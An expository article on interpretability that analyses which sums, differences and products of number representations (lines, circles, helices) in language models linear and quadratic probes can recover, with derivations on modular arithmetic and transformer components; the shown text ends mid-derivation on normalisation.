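# Can linear probes recover sums, differences and products of quantities encoded in language models?

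## How do language models encode quantities, and what does a linear probe measure?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It represents each word or number in the text as a long list of numerical values, called activations. Interpretability researchers study these values to learn what information a model holds and in what form. One of their most common tools is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a quantity, such as the value of a number in the text or the day of the week. Probes recover many single quantities well. It is less clear which compound quantities they can recover. A compound quantity, such as a sum, difference or product, depends on two or more other quantities, called operands. Whether a probe can recover it depends largely on how the model stores the operands.

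### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. Llama 3, for instance, has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Each token starts as a fixed vector, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which acts on one position at a time. Because the MLP is nonlinear, it can respond to combinations of values in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

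Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write as

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where hˡ is the vector after layer l, aˡ the output of that layer's attention and mˡ the output of its MLP. The running vector h is the residual stream. In models of the size discussed here it has several thousand entries, so there is room for many pieces of information to sit in it side by side.

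### The linear probe

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, records h at one layer and one token position, and looks for weights w and a constant c such that

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + c

comes as close as possible to the known quantity y. The model itself stays frozen throughout. With thousands of weights to adjust, a probe can match a few hundred examples by luck alone, so the score that counts comes from held-out examples that played no part in the fitting. The usual score is

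R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. This is the share of the variance in y that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

A model has only one embedding for the token 42, so a probe on embeddings must be tested on numbers held out of its training data. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested their probes this way in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They also found that accuracy fell to zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order.

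A high held-out R² shows that a weighted sum of the activations at that point in the network can recover the quantity, but not that the model uses it. The standard test for use is patching, in which the researcher replaces part of the activations in one run with those from another run, or with a constructed value, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

### Numbers on a line

The simplest way to store a quantity is a line encoding, in which the activation moves along one direction as the quantity grows. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used linear probes to look for such directions in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They gave the models 9,000 addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, split 80/10/10 between training, validation and testing. Since the numbers ran from tens to billions, the probes predicted log₂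 of each number. At every layer, R² on unseen questions was high, but fewer than half of the predictions fell within 1 per cent of the true number.

These two findings are compatible because, over such a wide range of numbers, R² mostly reflects whether the probe gets the magnitude right. If lengths are spread evenly from two to ten digits, log₂ of the number has a standard deviation of about 8.6. A probe with an R² of 0.999 would still typically miss by 0.27 in log₂, which is an error of roughly a fifth in the number itself (2^0.27 ≈ 1.21).

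A probe could score well by picking up only the number of digits. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues also fitted probes to random numbers with as many digits as the real operands. These probes did consistently worse, so the activations carry more than length. A small nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units did not clearly outperform the linear one, so they concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. They also took the direction of the probe for the model's own answer and added it to six consecutive layers of Mistral-7B. This made the model output a larger number in 73 per cent of cases, though the criterion was loose because an increase of any size counted as a success.

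### Days, months and digits on circles

A line is an awkward place for the days of the week, because it puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. A periodic encoding avoids the problem. It stores a quantity x as the pair

cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)

which is a point on a circle that comes round again after T steps. T is the period, and each of the two components is a Fourier feature. August, as month 8 of 12, sits at 8 × 30 = 240 degrees, or at the point (−0.5, −0.87). A linear probe can read either coordinate. Turning the two readings back into a month means computing an angle, a nonlinear step that the researcher carries out afterwards.

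By 2024 there was good evidence that small networks trained only on modular arithmetic use such circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them in models trained on ordinary text. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break each activation into a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. When they grouped similar directions together, they found days of the week and months arranged in calendar order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

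Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a pair of linear probes to the circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day or month, and replaced everything else in that vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire vector from a prompt about that day. When they also placed points inside and outside the circle, the results suggested that Mistral 7B encodes the day in the angle. A circle in the activations does not guarantee that the model can calculate with it. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems.

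Later work has confirmed the circular arrangement but found evidence against the suggestion that it represents time continuously. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) recovered the circles in Llama-3.1-8B at the position of the day or month word. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the circle might represent time continuously because "very early" on a given day moved the point towards the day before. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced this shift but found that it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. The weekday circle is therefore better described as seven separate points arranged in a ring. This matters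 little for arithmetic on whole days, since the formula uses only those seven points.

Language models also represent the digits of ordinary numbers on circles. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the errors Llama 3 8B makes when it adds seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, which suggests one wrong digit more than a slightly wrong value. They fitted a separate circular probe to each base 10 digit, using 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for validation. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Probes for base 5 digits came next, at 67 and 72 per cent, and no other base reached 20 per cent. A single probe that placed the whole number on a circle of 2,000 steps was right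 for under 1 per cent of numbers.

To test whether the model uses these digit circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10 and turn 375 into 325. The model produced the exact intended number only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the digit, although the result was close in about half the cases. A random number would match 0.1 per cent of the time. So the circles affect the output, but the model probably also stores the number elsewhere, and Levy and Geva acknowledge that there may be redundant copies.

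They also report that plain linear probes were worse at reading digits than circular ones. This is partly because a digit rises from 0 to 9 and then drops back to 0, and no weighted sum of one cosine and one sine can reproduce that drop. If the model encoded the digit only as a period-10 circle, the best linear probe for the digit would reach an R² of only 0.63 (taking all ten digits as equally common), even though the circle's two coordinates determine the digit exactly. A linear probe predicting the cosine and sine from the same activations would reach an R² of 1.

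### The helix

Lines and circles can coexist. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the integers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that a line together with circles of several periods describes the activations well. In GPT-J the direction of greatest variation rises roughly in step with the number from 0 to 99, while a Fourier analysis shows strong components at periods 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly for its size in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, like a spring, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix:

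h(a) = C · B(a)

Here B(a) is a list of nine values, the number a itself and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. C is a fitted matrix that places those nine values in the residual stream. For the number 17 the circles give:

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
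| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 0.48 | 0.88 |

With the line coordinate first, B(17) = [17, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48, 0.88]. The number 27 leaves the same remainders for periods 2, 5 and 10, so six of its nine values are identical to those of 17, and only the line and period-100 coordinates differ. The numbers 17 and 18 are close together on the line, but they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle and 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle. The short periods thus add precision that the line lacks, which may be why the line probes of Zhu and colleagues recovered the magnitude but not the exact number.

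Patching experiments also support the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation of the first operand in an addition problem with its fitted helix, the score of the correct answer rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original vector. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial in the operand by only 3.09. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, however, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activations (their leading principal components), so the representation of numbers seems to have some structure that the helix doesn't capture.

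Later studies found periodic encodings in many models. Kadlčík and colleagues compared probes on the number embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. A probe built from sines and cosines recovered unseen integers almost perfectly and consistently beat the straight-line probe. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely show the wave pattern although the model adds and subtracts with very few errors. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the test to numbers inside natural sentences and to every layer of six models. Their sinusoidal probes read held-out numbers with more than 90 per cent accuracy in most cases, and accuracy was lower mainly in the first and last layers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different kinds of network develop the same strong components at periods 2, 5 and 10, but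 that a strong component at period T does not guarantee that a probe can read a number's remainder modulo T.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis underlies much of this work. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as the claim that a network encodes information as a weighted sum of feature vectors. The hypothesis has two main readings, both called "linear".

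On the stricter reading every concept has a single direction, and the residual stream is a sum

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

in which each v is a fixed direction and each f is one number giving the strength or value of a concept. The looser reading allows a concept to occupy a low-dimensional subspace, so that

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each f may now be a short list of numbers, such as a cosine and a sine, and each V is a matrix that places the list in the residual stream. Both readings agree that the contributions of different concepts add up.

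The circles contradict the stricter reading, because a circle cannot be reduced to two separate one-dimensional features, a cosine and a sine. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude can be separated this way, but a circle's coordinates constrain each other. Where the cosine is 1, the sine has to be 0, and rotating the axes does not remove the dependence. The looser reading is compatible with circles, and Engels and colleagues regard their features as linear in that sense. Whether it also fits the evidence on compound quantities is a separate question.

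If the looser reading is right, the same residual stream can hold two operands in separate subspaces, and a separate linear probe can recover each. Suppose that, for the prompt "What month is six months after August?", one probe recovers 8 for August at some layer and another recovers the 6. A third probe might then recover their sum, 14. This is a realistic target, since Feucht and colleagues present evidence that Llama-3.1-8B computes 14 as an intermediate step toward "February". But a linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, so it could add the 8 and the 6 itself even if no part of the model had ever added them. Recovering 14 therefore wouldn't show whether the model or the probe did the addition.

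## Which sums, differences and products can a linear readout of two separate encodings express?

Suppose that at some layer and token position the residual stream holds two operands, a and b, and that no nonlinear step has mixed them yet. The activation then has the form

h = Uφ(a) + Vφ(b)

where φ is the encoding, a list of values computed from one number, and U and V are fixed matrices that place the two lists in the residual stream. For a circle of period T, φ(a) lists the cosine and sine of the angle α = 2πa/T, and φ(b) lists those of β = 2πb/T. For August plus six months, α is 240 degrees and β is 180 degrees, so h contains the four values cos α = −0.5, sin α = −0.87, cos β = −1 and sin β = 0. Other information at the same position, such as the wording of the prompt, adds further terms to h. The formula omits them because they do not depend on a or b.

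### Every linear readout is an additive function

A linear probe computes w·h + c. Substituting the expression for h gives

w·h + c = (Uᵀw)·φ(a) + (Vᵀw)·φ(b) + c

The first term on the right depends only on a and the second only on b, so the readout has the form f(a) + g(b). This is the additive-readout theorem: when the residual stream holds two operands in separate terms, every linear probe on it computes an additive function of them.

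The argument works for any φ, whether it contains dozens of cosines and sines with different periods, the nine values of the helix, or a separate entry for every possible number. A longer list of values lets the probe express more functions f and g, but it never adds a term that mixes a and b. If U and V place the stored values in linearly independent directions, the probe can read any weighted sum of those values exactly.

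How close can an additive function come to a target y(a, b) that is not additive? Statisticians answer this with a decomposition called the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state it for any number of variables. With two independent operands it reads

y(a, b) = ȳ + m₁(a) + m₂(b) + r(a, b)

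Here ȳ is the overall average of y. The term m₁(a) is the average of y over all values of b with a held fixed, minus ȳ. The term m₂(b) is defined the same way with a and b exchanged, and the interaction r is the remainder.

By construction, r averages to zero over b for every fixed a, and over a for every fixed b. It is therefore uncorrelated with every function of a alone and every function of b alone, and so with every additive function. A linear probe cannot predict any of the variance in r. The best it can do is ȳ + m₁(a) + m₂(b), which gives

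highest possible R² = (Var m₁ + Var m₂) / Var y

*Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) derives the same result in terms of error, showing that the error of the best approximation equals the variance of the omitted terms. *Fast Hyperbolic Wavelet Regression meets ANOVA* (2021) sets out the decomposition for periodic functions, the relevant case for circles.

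The formula assumes that a and b are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. The additive approximation in *Additive models in high dimensions* is likewise optimal for independent variables but not necessarily for dependent ones. In the extreme case where b equals a in every prompt, cos(α + β) is cos 2α. This is a function of one operand, so a probe can read it perfectly from an encoding that includes a circle of half the period.

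### Sums and differences on a circle

Four standard identities expand the sum and the difference of two angles:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

sin(α − β) = sin α cos β − cos α sin β

Every term on the right multiplies a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. Suppose that b takes each value in the cycle equally often. Its points are then evenly spaced around the circle, so cos β and sin β both average to zero. With a held fixed, each of the four expressions is a weighted sum of cos β and sin β, so it averages to zero as well. The same holds with the operands exchanged. Both m₁ and m₂ are therefore zero everywhere, and the target consists entirely of interaction. The highest possible R² is exactly 0. (For T = 2 the sines are always zero, so only the cosine targets are of interest.)

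A linear probe cannot read the product cos α cos β either. With a fixed, the product averages to zero over b because cos β does. The same result follows from writing the product as half the sum of cos(α + β) and cos(α − β), since a linear probe can read neither term.

Storing more harmonics (cosines and sines with shorter periods) does not help, because they would let the probe fit a more complicated m₁, but m₁ is zero. *Additive models in high dimensions* notes that for some functions a constant is the best approximation, even among additive functions that allow some interaction, and cos(α + β) is about the simplest two-variable example. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, use a similar fact to analyze how networks learn modular addition. Their target equals 1 when a proposed answer is the correct sum modulo p and 0 otherwise. Its best approximation by functions of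 single inputs is the constant 1/p, the rate at which a random guess is right.

A linear probe for cos(α + β) has to give cos α the same weight for every b, but in the month problems the right weight changes with b. When b is 12 months, cos(α + β) equals cos α, so the right weight is 1. When b is 6 months, it equals −cos α, so the right weight is −1. When b is 3 months, it equals −sin α, so the right weight is 0. Over the full cycle of b, the best single weight is zero. The 144 month problems that Engels and colleagues posed combine twelve months with twelve step lengths, so they cover the full cycle in both operands. If h contained only the two separate circles, the best linear probe for the cosine of the answer would do no better across those problems than predicting zero every time.

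A linear probe can read cos α + cos β perfectly by giving each cosine a weight of 1, but this quantity is not a substitute for cos(α + β). August plus six months and January plus one month both lead to February, so cos(α + β) is 0.5 in both cases. But cos α + cos β is −1.5 for August and six months and 1.73 for January and one month. A perfect readout of cos α + cos β is therefore no evidence that the model has found the resulting month.

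In all these cases h completely determines the answer, since the four values are enough to work out February. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses the difference between information being present in a representation and being linearly decodable from it. Two separate circles are an extreme case, because they fully determine the sum but a linear readout of it has an R² of zero.

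### Lines, logarithms and ordinary products

In a line encoding, φ(x) = x, so the activation is h = ua + vb for two directions u and v. If the directions differ, a linear probe can read a and b separately and recover any weighted sum of them exactly, including a + b (weights 1 and 1) and a − b (weights 1 and −1). A probe could therefore produce the 14 in the August example even if the model does no addition.

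The ordinary product ab is not an additive function of a and b. Raising a by 1 raises ab by b, whereas in an additive function the effect of raising a by 1 does not depend on b.

Logarithms remove the problem for positive numbers, because log(ab) = log a + log b. If the model encodes log a and log b linearly, a linear probe can recover the logarithms of the product ab and the ratio a/b exactly. For 7 × 8, the base 2 logarithms are 2.81 and 3, which add up to 5.81, or log₂ 56. To get 56 itself, the researcher must then raise 2 to that power, which is a nonlinear step outside the probe. Zhu and colleagues used probes that predicted log₂ of each number. A similar probe trained on the logarithm of a product could score well by adding two logarithms that the model stores separately.

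Even without logarithms, a probe for ab can achieve a high score. Let a and b be independent and uniform on the integers from 0 to 99. Each has mean μ = 49.5 and variance σ² = 833.25. With a held fixed, the product averages μa, so the best additive approximation is μa + μb − μ². This is already a weighted sum of a and b, and storing circles next to the line would not improve it. What it misses is the interaction (a − μ)(b − μ), whose variance is σ⁴. Hence

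R² = 2μ²σ² / (2μ²σ² + σ⁴) = 2μ² / (2μ² + σ²) = 4900.5 / 5733.75 ≈ 0.85

The probe reaches an R² of 0.85 because large operands tend to have large products, so the score is not good evidence of multiplication. The probe's typical error is σ², or about 833, and it predicts −1,708 for 7 × 8. R² also changes with the range of the numbers, although the task is still multiplication. It rises to 0.98 for integers from 50 to 99 and falls to exactly 0 for integers from −50 to 50, whose mean is zero.

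Overlap of this kind is common in arithmetic. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases counted as decodable, and for most pairs of quantities the probes' subspaces were more closely aligned than expected by chance. The paper attributes this partly to related quantities being functions of the same digits, and concludes that accuracy alone is not evidence of structure specific to one quantity.

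The table below gives the best linear R² for each target under three encodings. "Partial" means that R² is between 0 and 1 and depends on the range of the operands. The operands are independent and, for targets written with angles, uniform over full cycles. The logarithms require positive numbers.

| Target | a and b on lines | log a and log b on lines | a and b on one circle each |
|---|---|---|---|
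| a + b, a − b | 1 | partial | partial (0.63 for digits, T = 10) |
| ab | partial (0.85 for 0–99) | partial | partial (0.53 for digits, T = 10) |
| log(ab), log(a/b) | partial | 1 | partial |
| cos α + cos β | partial (0.04 for T = 12) | partial | 1 |
| cos(α + β), cos(α − β) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sin(α + β), sin(α − β) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cos α cos β | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe also recovers nothing of a product modulo a prime p from separate encodings of its factors, even though discrete logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Every prime has a number g whose powers run through all the remainders from 1 to p − 1, and the discrete logarithm of a is the exponent of g that gives a. With p = 7 and g = 3, the remainders 4 and 5 are given by 3⁴ and 3⁵. Their product is 20, which leaves remainder 6. The exponents add up to 9, which wraps round to 3 because the powers repeat every six steps,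 and 3³ = 27 also leaves remainder 6. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) found that a small transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 stores its inputs as cosines and sines of these exponents, which lie on a circle of p − 1 steps. If two such inputs sit side by side, a linear probe recovers nothing of the cosine and sine of their combined exponent, just as it recovers nothing of those of α + β.

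### Operands that cover only part of a circle

The zeros depend on cos β and sin β averaging to zero. When the numbers in the prompts cover only part of the cycle, the averages are no longer zero and some of the target becomes additive.

Take angles spread evenly from 0 to 180 degrees. The cosine still averages to zero, but the sine averages 2/π, or about 0.64. With α held fixed, sin(α + β) therefore averages 0.64 cos α, which the probe can read. The two such terms, one for each operand, have a combined variance of 4/π² ≈ 0.405. The target itself has a variance of 0.5, so

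R² = 0.405 / 0.5 ≈ 0.81

For cos(α + β), the corresponding average is −0.64 sin α. Over this half circle, the sine ranges only from 0 to 1, while the cosine ranges from −1 to 1, so the two additive terms have much less variance here. Together they have a variance of 0.077, compared with 0.336 for the target, so R² is only 0.23.

This gap between sine and cosine depends on where the half circle starts. If the angles run from −45 to 135 degrees instead, the figures swap, and the probe reaches 0.23 for the sine and 0.81 for the cosine. The starting point doesn't matter for differences, since rotating both operands by the same amount leaves α − β unchanged. A probe for sin(α − β) reaches 0.81 on any half circle, and a probe for cos(α − β) reaches 0.23. The integers from 0 to 49 on a period-100 circle cover almost exactly half of it and give the same figures to two decimal places. If a probe reads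 the sine of a sum much better than its cosine, the gap may therefore come from the choice of prompts rather than from anything the model has computed.

Separate linear encodings of a and b explain almost none of the variance in the cosine and sine of 2π(a + b)/T when the operands are spread evenly over close to a whole number of cycles. Feucht and colleagues fitted linear probes for these targets, at every period T up to 150, to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of prompts such as "17+25=", with both operands between 1 and 199. For periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the 199 possible values of each operand are one short of a whole number of cycles. If every pair is equally common, the highest R² that separate encodings could produce at these periods is below 0.0001. At period 150 the values cover about one and a third cycles, and the limit rises to about 0.08. A probe can score well above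 these limits only if the activations contain a term that mixes a and b.

### Choosing the right remainder

Researchers often want a probe to output the answer itself instead of a cosine. They usually fit one linear score for each possible answer, or class, and take the class with the highest score. An R² of zero does not determine how well this works, because the correct class only needs the highest score, not a particular value.

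For the task (a + b) mod p, with a and b each running over the remainders 0 to p − 1, every score is still additive:

s_c(a, b) = f_c(a) + g_c(b)

If such scores gave the right answer for all p² pairs, class a + b would score higher than class a + b + 1 (both modulo p) for every pair, so its total over all pairs would also be higher. When a is fixed and b runs through its p values, a + b passes through every class exactly once, so the f part of its total is the sum of f_c(a) over all a and all c. Fixing b and varying a shows in the same way that the g part is the sum of g_c(b) over all b and all c. But a + b + 1 also passes through every class exactly once, so its total is the same, which is a contradiction. The scores must therefore give a wrong answer for at least one pair, whatever encoding the model uses for the separate operands.

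Line encodings show where the errors fall. A probe can build the scores

s_c = 2c(a + b) − c²

which are highest for the class closest to the ordinary sum a + b. (They equal −(a + b − c)² apart from a term that is the same for every class.) The answer is right whenever a + b is at most p − 1, which is true of p(p + 1)/2 of the p² pairs. Accuracy is therefore

(p + 1) / (2p)

which is 54 per cent for p = 12, or 78 of 144 pairs. Every failure occurs at the wrap-around. If January is month 0, August is month 7, and adding 6 gives 13. The highest class is 11, so the probe answers December instead of February.

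Rounding the ordinary sum gives 54 per cent accuracy, but a linear classifier can do better on the same encodings by moving its errors to rarer sums. For p = 12, classes 5 to 11 keep the sums 5 to 11 as their targets, while classes 0 to 4 are given the sums 12 to 16. With c in the score replaced by each class's target sum, the probe is correct for every sum from 5 to 16. For example, it now correctly gives February for August plus six months. The remaining errors are at the lowest and highest sums, which few pairs produce, and accuracy rises to 108 of 144 pairs, or 75 per cent.

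Additive scores cannot give more than 75 per cent accuracy when p is even. For any a and b, adding p/2 to neither, one or both of them gives four pairs. The correct answer is the remainder a + b for two of these pairs and a + b + p/2 for the other two. Swapping the two answers leaves the total of the four scores unchanged, by the same counting as before, so the correct answer cannot score highest for all four pairs. All p² pairs divide into such groups of four, and each group contains at least one error. An accuracy of 75 per cent on the month task, far above the 8 per cent expected from guessing, is possible without any step that combines the operands.

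A small nonlinear step is enough to handle the wrap-around. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, can compute (a + b) mod N exactly from a and b encoded on lines, even if each input is off by up to 1/16. The network needs at most 4N + 2 of these units, or 50 for the twelve months. Huang and Li (2025) show in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two sine units are enough to compute the exact modular sum of any fixed number of terms. In effect, the sine units wrap the ordinary sum onto a circle, where a linear score for each class can pick out the answer.

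Hidden states can determine a modular answer that a linear probe fails to recover. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained models on modular arithmetic with a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. That stage reached about 95 per cent accuracy on validation data, while a separate linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20 per cent. In some runs the model developed a Fourier structure anyway, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. The other runs did not necessarily keep the operands apart, because their hidden states could have mixed a and b in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

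### Period 2 and exclusive-or

On a circle of period 2 there are only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd numbers. The sine is always zero, and the cosine is a sign, cos(πa), which is +1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd. The identities for sums and differences then collapse into one:

cos(π(a + b)) = cos(π(a − b)) = cos(πa) cos(πb)

| a | b | Product of signs | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
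| even | even | +1 | even | even |
| even | odd | −1 | odd | odd |
| odd | even | −1 | odd | odd |
| odd | odd | +1 | even | even |

At period 2, the sum, the difference and the product of the two numbers' parity signs (+1 for even, −1 for odd) all encode whether exactly one of the numbers is odd (exclusive-or). So at this period, no probe of any kind can distinguish a model that has computed a sum from one that has computed a difference or multiplied the signs. This affects real encodings, because the number representations that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J have a strong component at period 2.

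Exclusive-or is also the smallest case of the classification proof. For any additive score, the values for (even, even) and (odd, odd) add up to the same total as those for (even, odd) and (odd, even), but the target's totals are 2 and −2. The best linear fit has an R² of 0, and a linear classifier gets at most three of the four cases right. The same limit applies to decoding brain activity. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the direction of a reward depends on the exclusive-or of two cues. A linear decoder can read it from cells that respond to the combination of cues, but not from cells that each respond to only one.

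The product of two signs differs from the parity of the ordinary product. The number ab is odd only when both a and b are odd, which is the logical operation "and". A linear probe predicts this with an R² of 2/3, and a threshold on its output classifies all four cases correctly. A probe could therefore recover the parity of ab perfectly from two separate parities while failing completely on the parity of a + b.

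### Probes that can multiply

A quadratic probe may multiply pairs of activations before taking the weighted sum:

ŷ = Σ Qᵢⱼ hᵢ hⱼ + w·h + c

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) points out that a quadratic function of a vector h is a linear function of the products of its entries. A quadratic probe on h is therefore a linear probe on a longer vector that includes every product hᵢhⱼ.

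That list contains what the linear probe lacks. If U and V place their values in independent directions, four weighted sums of h give cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β. The product of two weighted sums of h is itself a weighted sum of the products hᵢhⱼ, so the quadratic probe can form cos α cos β and sin α sin β. Subtracting gives cos(α + β), adding gives cos(α − β), and the sines follow in the same way. For August plus six months the calculation is

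(−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

which is the cosine of February's 60 degrees. From line encodings the probe can form ab, and at period 2 it can form the product of signs, which is exclusive-or. Every target in the table that has an R² of 0, and the ordinary product too, becomes exact when the matching circles or lines are available.

The remainder (a + b) mod p also becomes exact if the model stores the operands on circles of period p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, give the scores that do this. For class c, with angle γ = 2πc/p, the score is

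cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

Once the cosine and sine of α + β are available, each class's score is a weighted sum of them, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct class. A quadratic probe on line encodings alone cannot compute the remainder exactly, because the remainder drops sharply where it wraps around, and no quadratic function has that shape.

Squaring is enough to produce the products. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, use the identity

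(cos α + cos β)² − (cos α − cos β)² = 4 cos α cos β

to build a network of squaring units that computes the class scores exactly, with eight units for each period. Each unit receives only a sum or difference of one value from a and one from b. The squaring creates the interaction, and the subtraction removes the terms that involve only one operand.

These results require that the probe can tell the two operands apart. If the model places both on the same circle in the same directions, so that U = V, the activation contains only the sums C = cos α + cos β and S = sin α + sin β. A quadratic probe can still recover the cosine of the difference exactly:

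(C² + S²)/2 − 1 = cos(α − β)

For the cosine of the sum, the corresponding expression contains two extra terms:

C² − S² = 2 cos(α + β) + cos 2α + cos 2β

The probe can remove cos 2α + cos 2β only if the activations also contain a circle with half the period. Otherwise, for full cycles of five or more steps, R² cannot exceed 2/3. No probe can recover sin(α − β) in this arrangement, because swapping a and b reverses its sign but leaves h unchanged.

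Quadratic probes have proved useful for detecting relations between two items. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tested whether probes can predict from the activations for two image patches if the patches belong to the same object. In the vision model DINOv2-Large, quadratic probes were clearly more accurate than linear ones from the middle layers onward. Like a sum, difference or product of two quantities, belonging to the same object is a property of the pair.

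An unrestricted quadratic probe can easily overfit, because Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at each position, which make about 8.4 million distinct products of two activations. A quadratic probe can also compute products itself, so its success on cos(α + β) doesn't prove that the model has combined the operands, just as a linear probe's success on a + b doesn't.

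## How does a small transformer combine two periodic quantities, and when can a probe see the result?

When two operands cover their full cycles, a linear probe cannot recover any of cos(α + β) until a nonlinear part of the model has combined the operands. Small transformers trained on modular addition are a good place to look for that part because they perform a single task, and researchers have worked out from the weights how several of them do it.

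### Parts of a transformer that can multiply

An attention head turns the vector at each earlier position into a value vector, using a fixed matrix, and outputs a weighted average of these value vectors. For a prompt of the form "a b =", a head at the "=" position outputs

A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b)

where A is the attention weight on a, and v(a) and v(b) are the value vectors. If A is constant, this is an additive function of the operands. But the weight normally depends on the tokens, and then the head multiplies. Suppose that A = ½ + γ(cos α − cos β) for some constant γ, and that one entry of v holds the sine. That entry of the output is

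½(sin α + sin β) + γ(cos α − cos β)(sin α − sin β)

Multiplying out the second term gives γ(½ sin 2α + ½ sin 2β − sin(α + β)). The sine of the sum appears along a fixed direction, together with terms that each depend on one operand.

The MLP can also multiply, at least roughly. Two ReLU units give an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x comes from a and y from b, four units can therefore compute

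|x + y| − |x − y| = 2xy / max(|x|, |y|)

This has the same sign as the product and equals twice the product when the larger of |x| and |y| is 1. At period 2, where each value is +1 or −1, four ReLU units compute exclusive-or exactly.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B have gated MLPs, which multiply more directly. A gated unit takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and outputs SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Since SiLU(g) − SiLU(−g) = g, subtracting the outputs of two units with the same u and opposite gates gives exactly g·u. Setting g = cos α and u = cos β gives cos α cos β. Two more units give sin α sin β, so four gated units are enough to compute cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

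Normalisation can mix operands too. Most language models rescale the residual stream before each attention block and each MLP by dividing it by a measure of its length. If the two operands lie on circles of radius 1 in separate, perpendicular planes, they always contribute 2 to the squared length, whatever their values. If they share a plane, the squared length of their sum is

(cos α + cos β)² + (sin α + sin β)² = 2 + 2cos(α − β)

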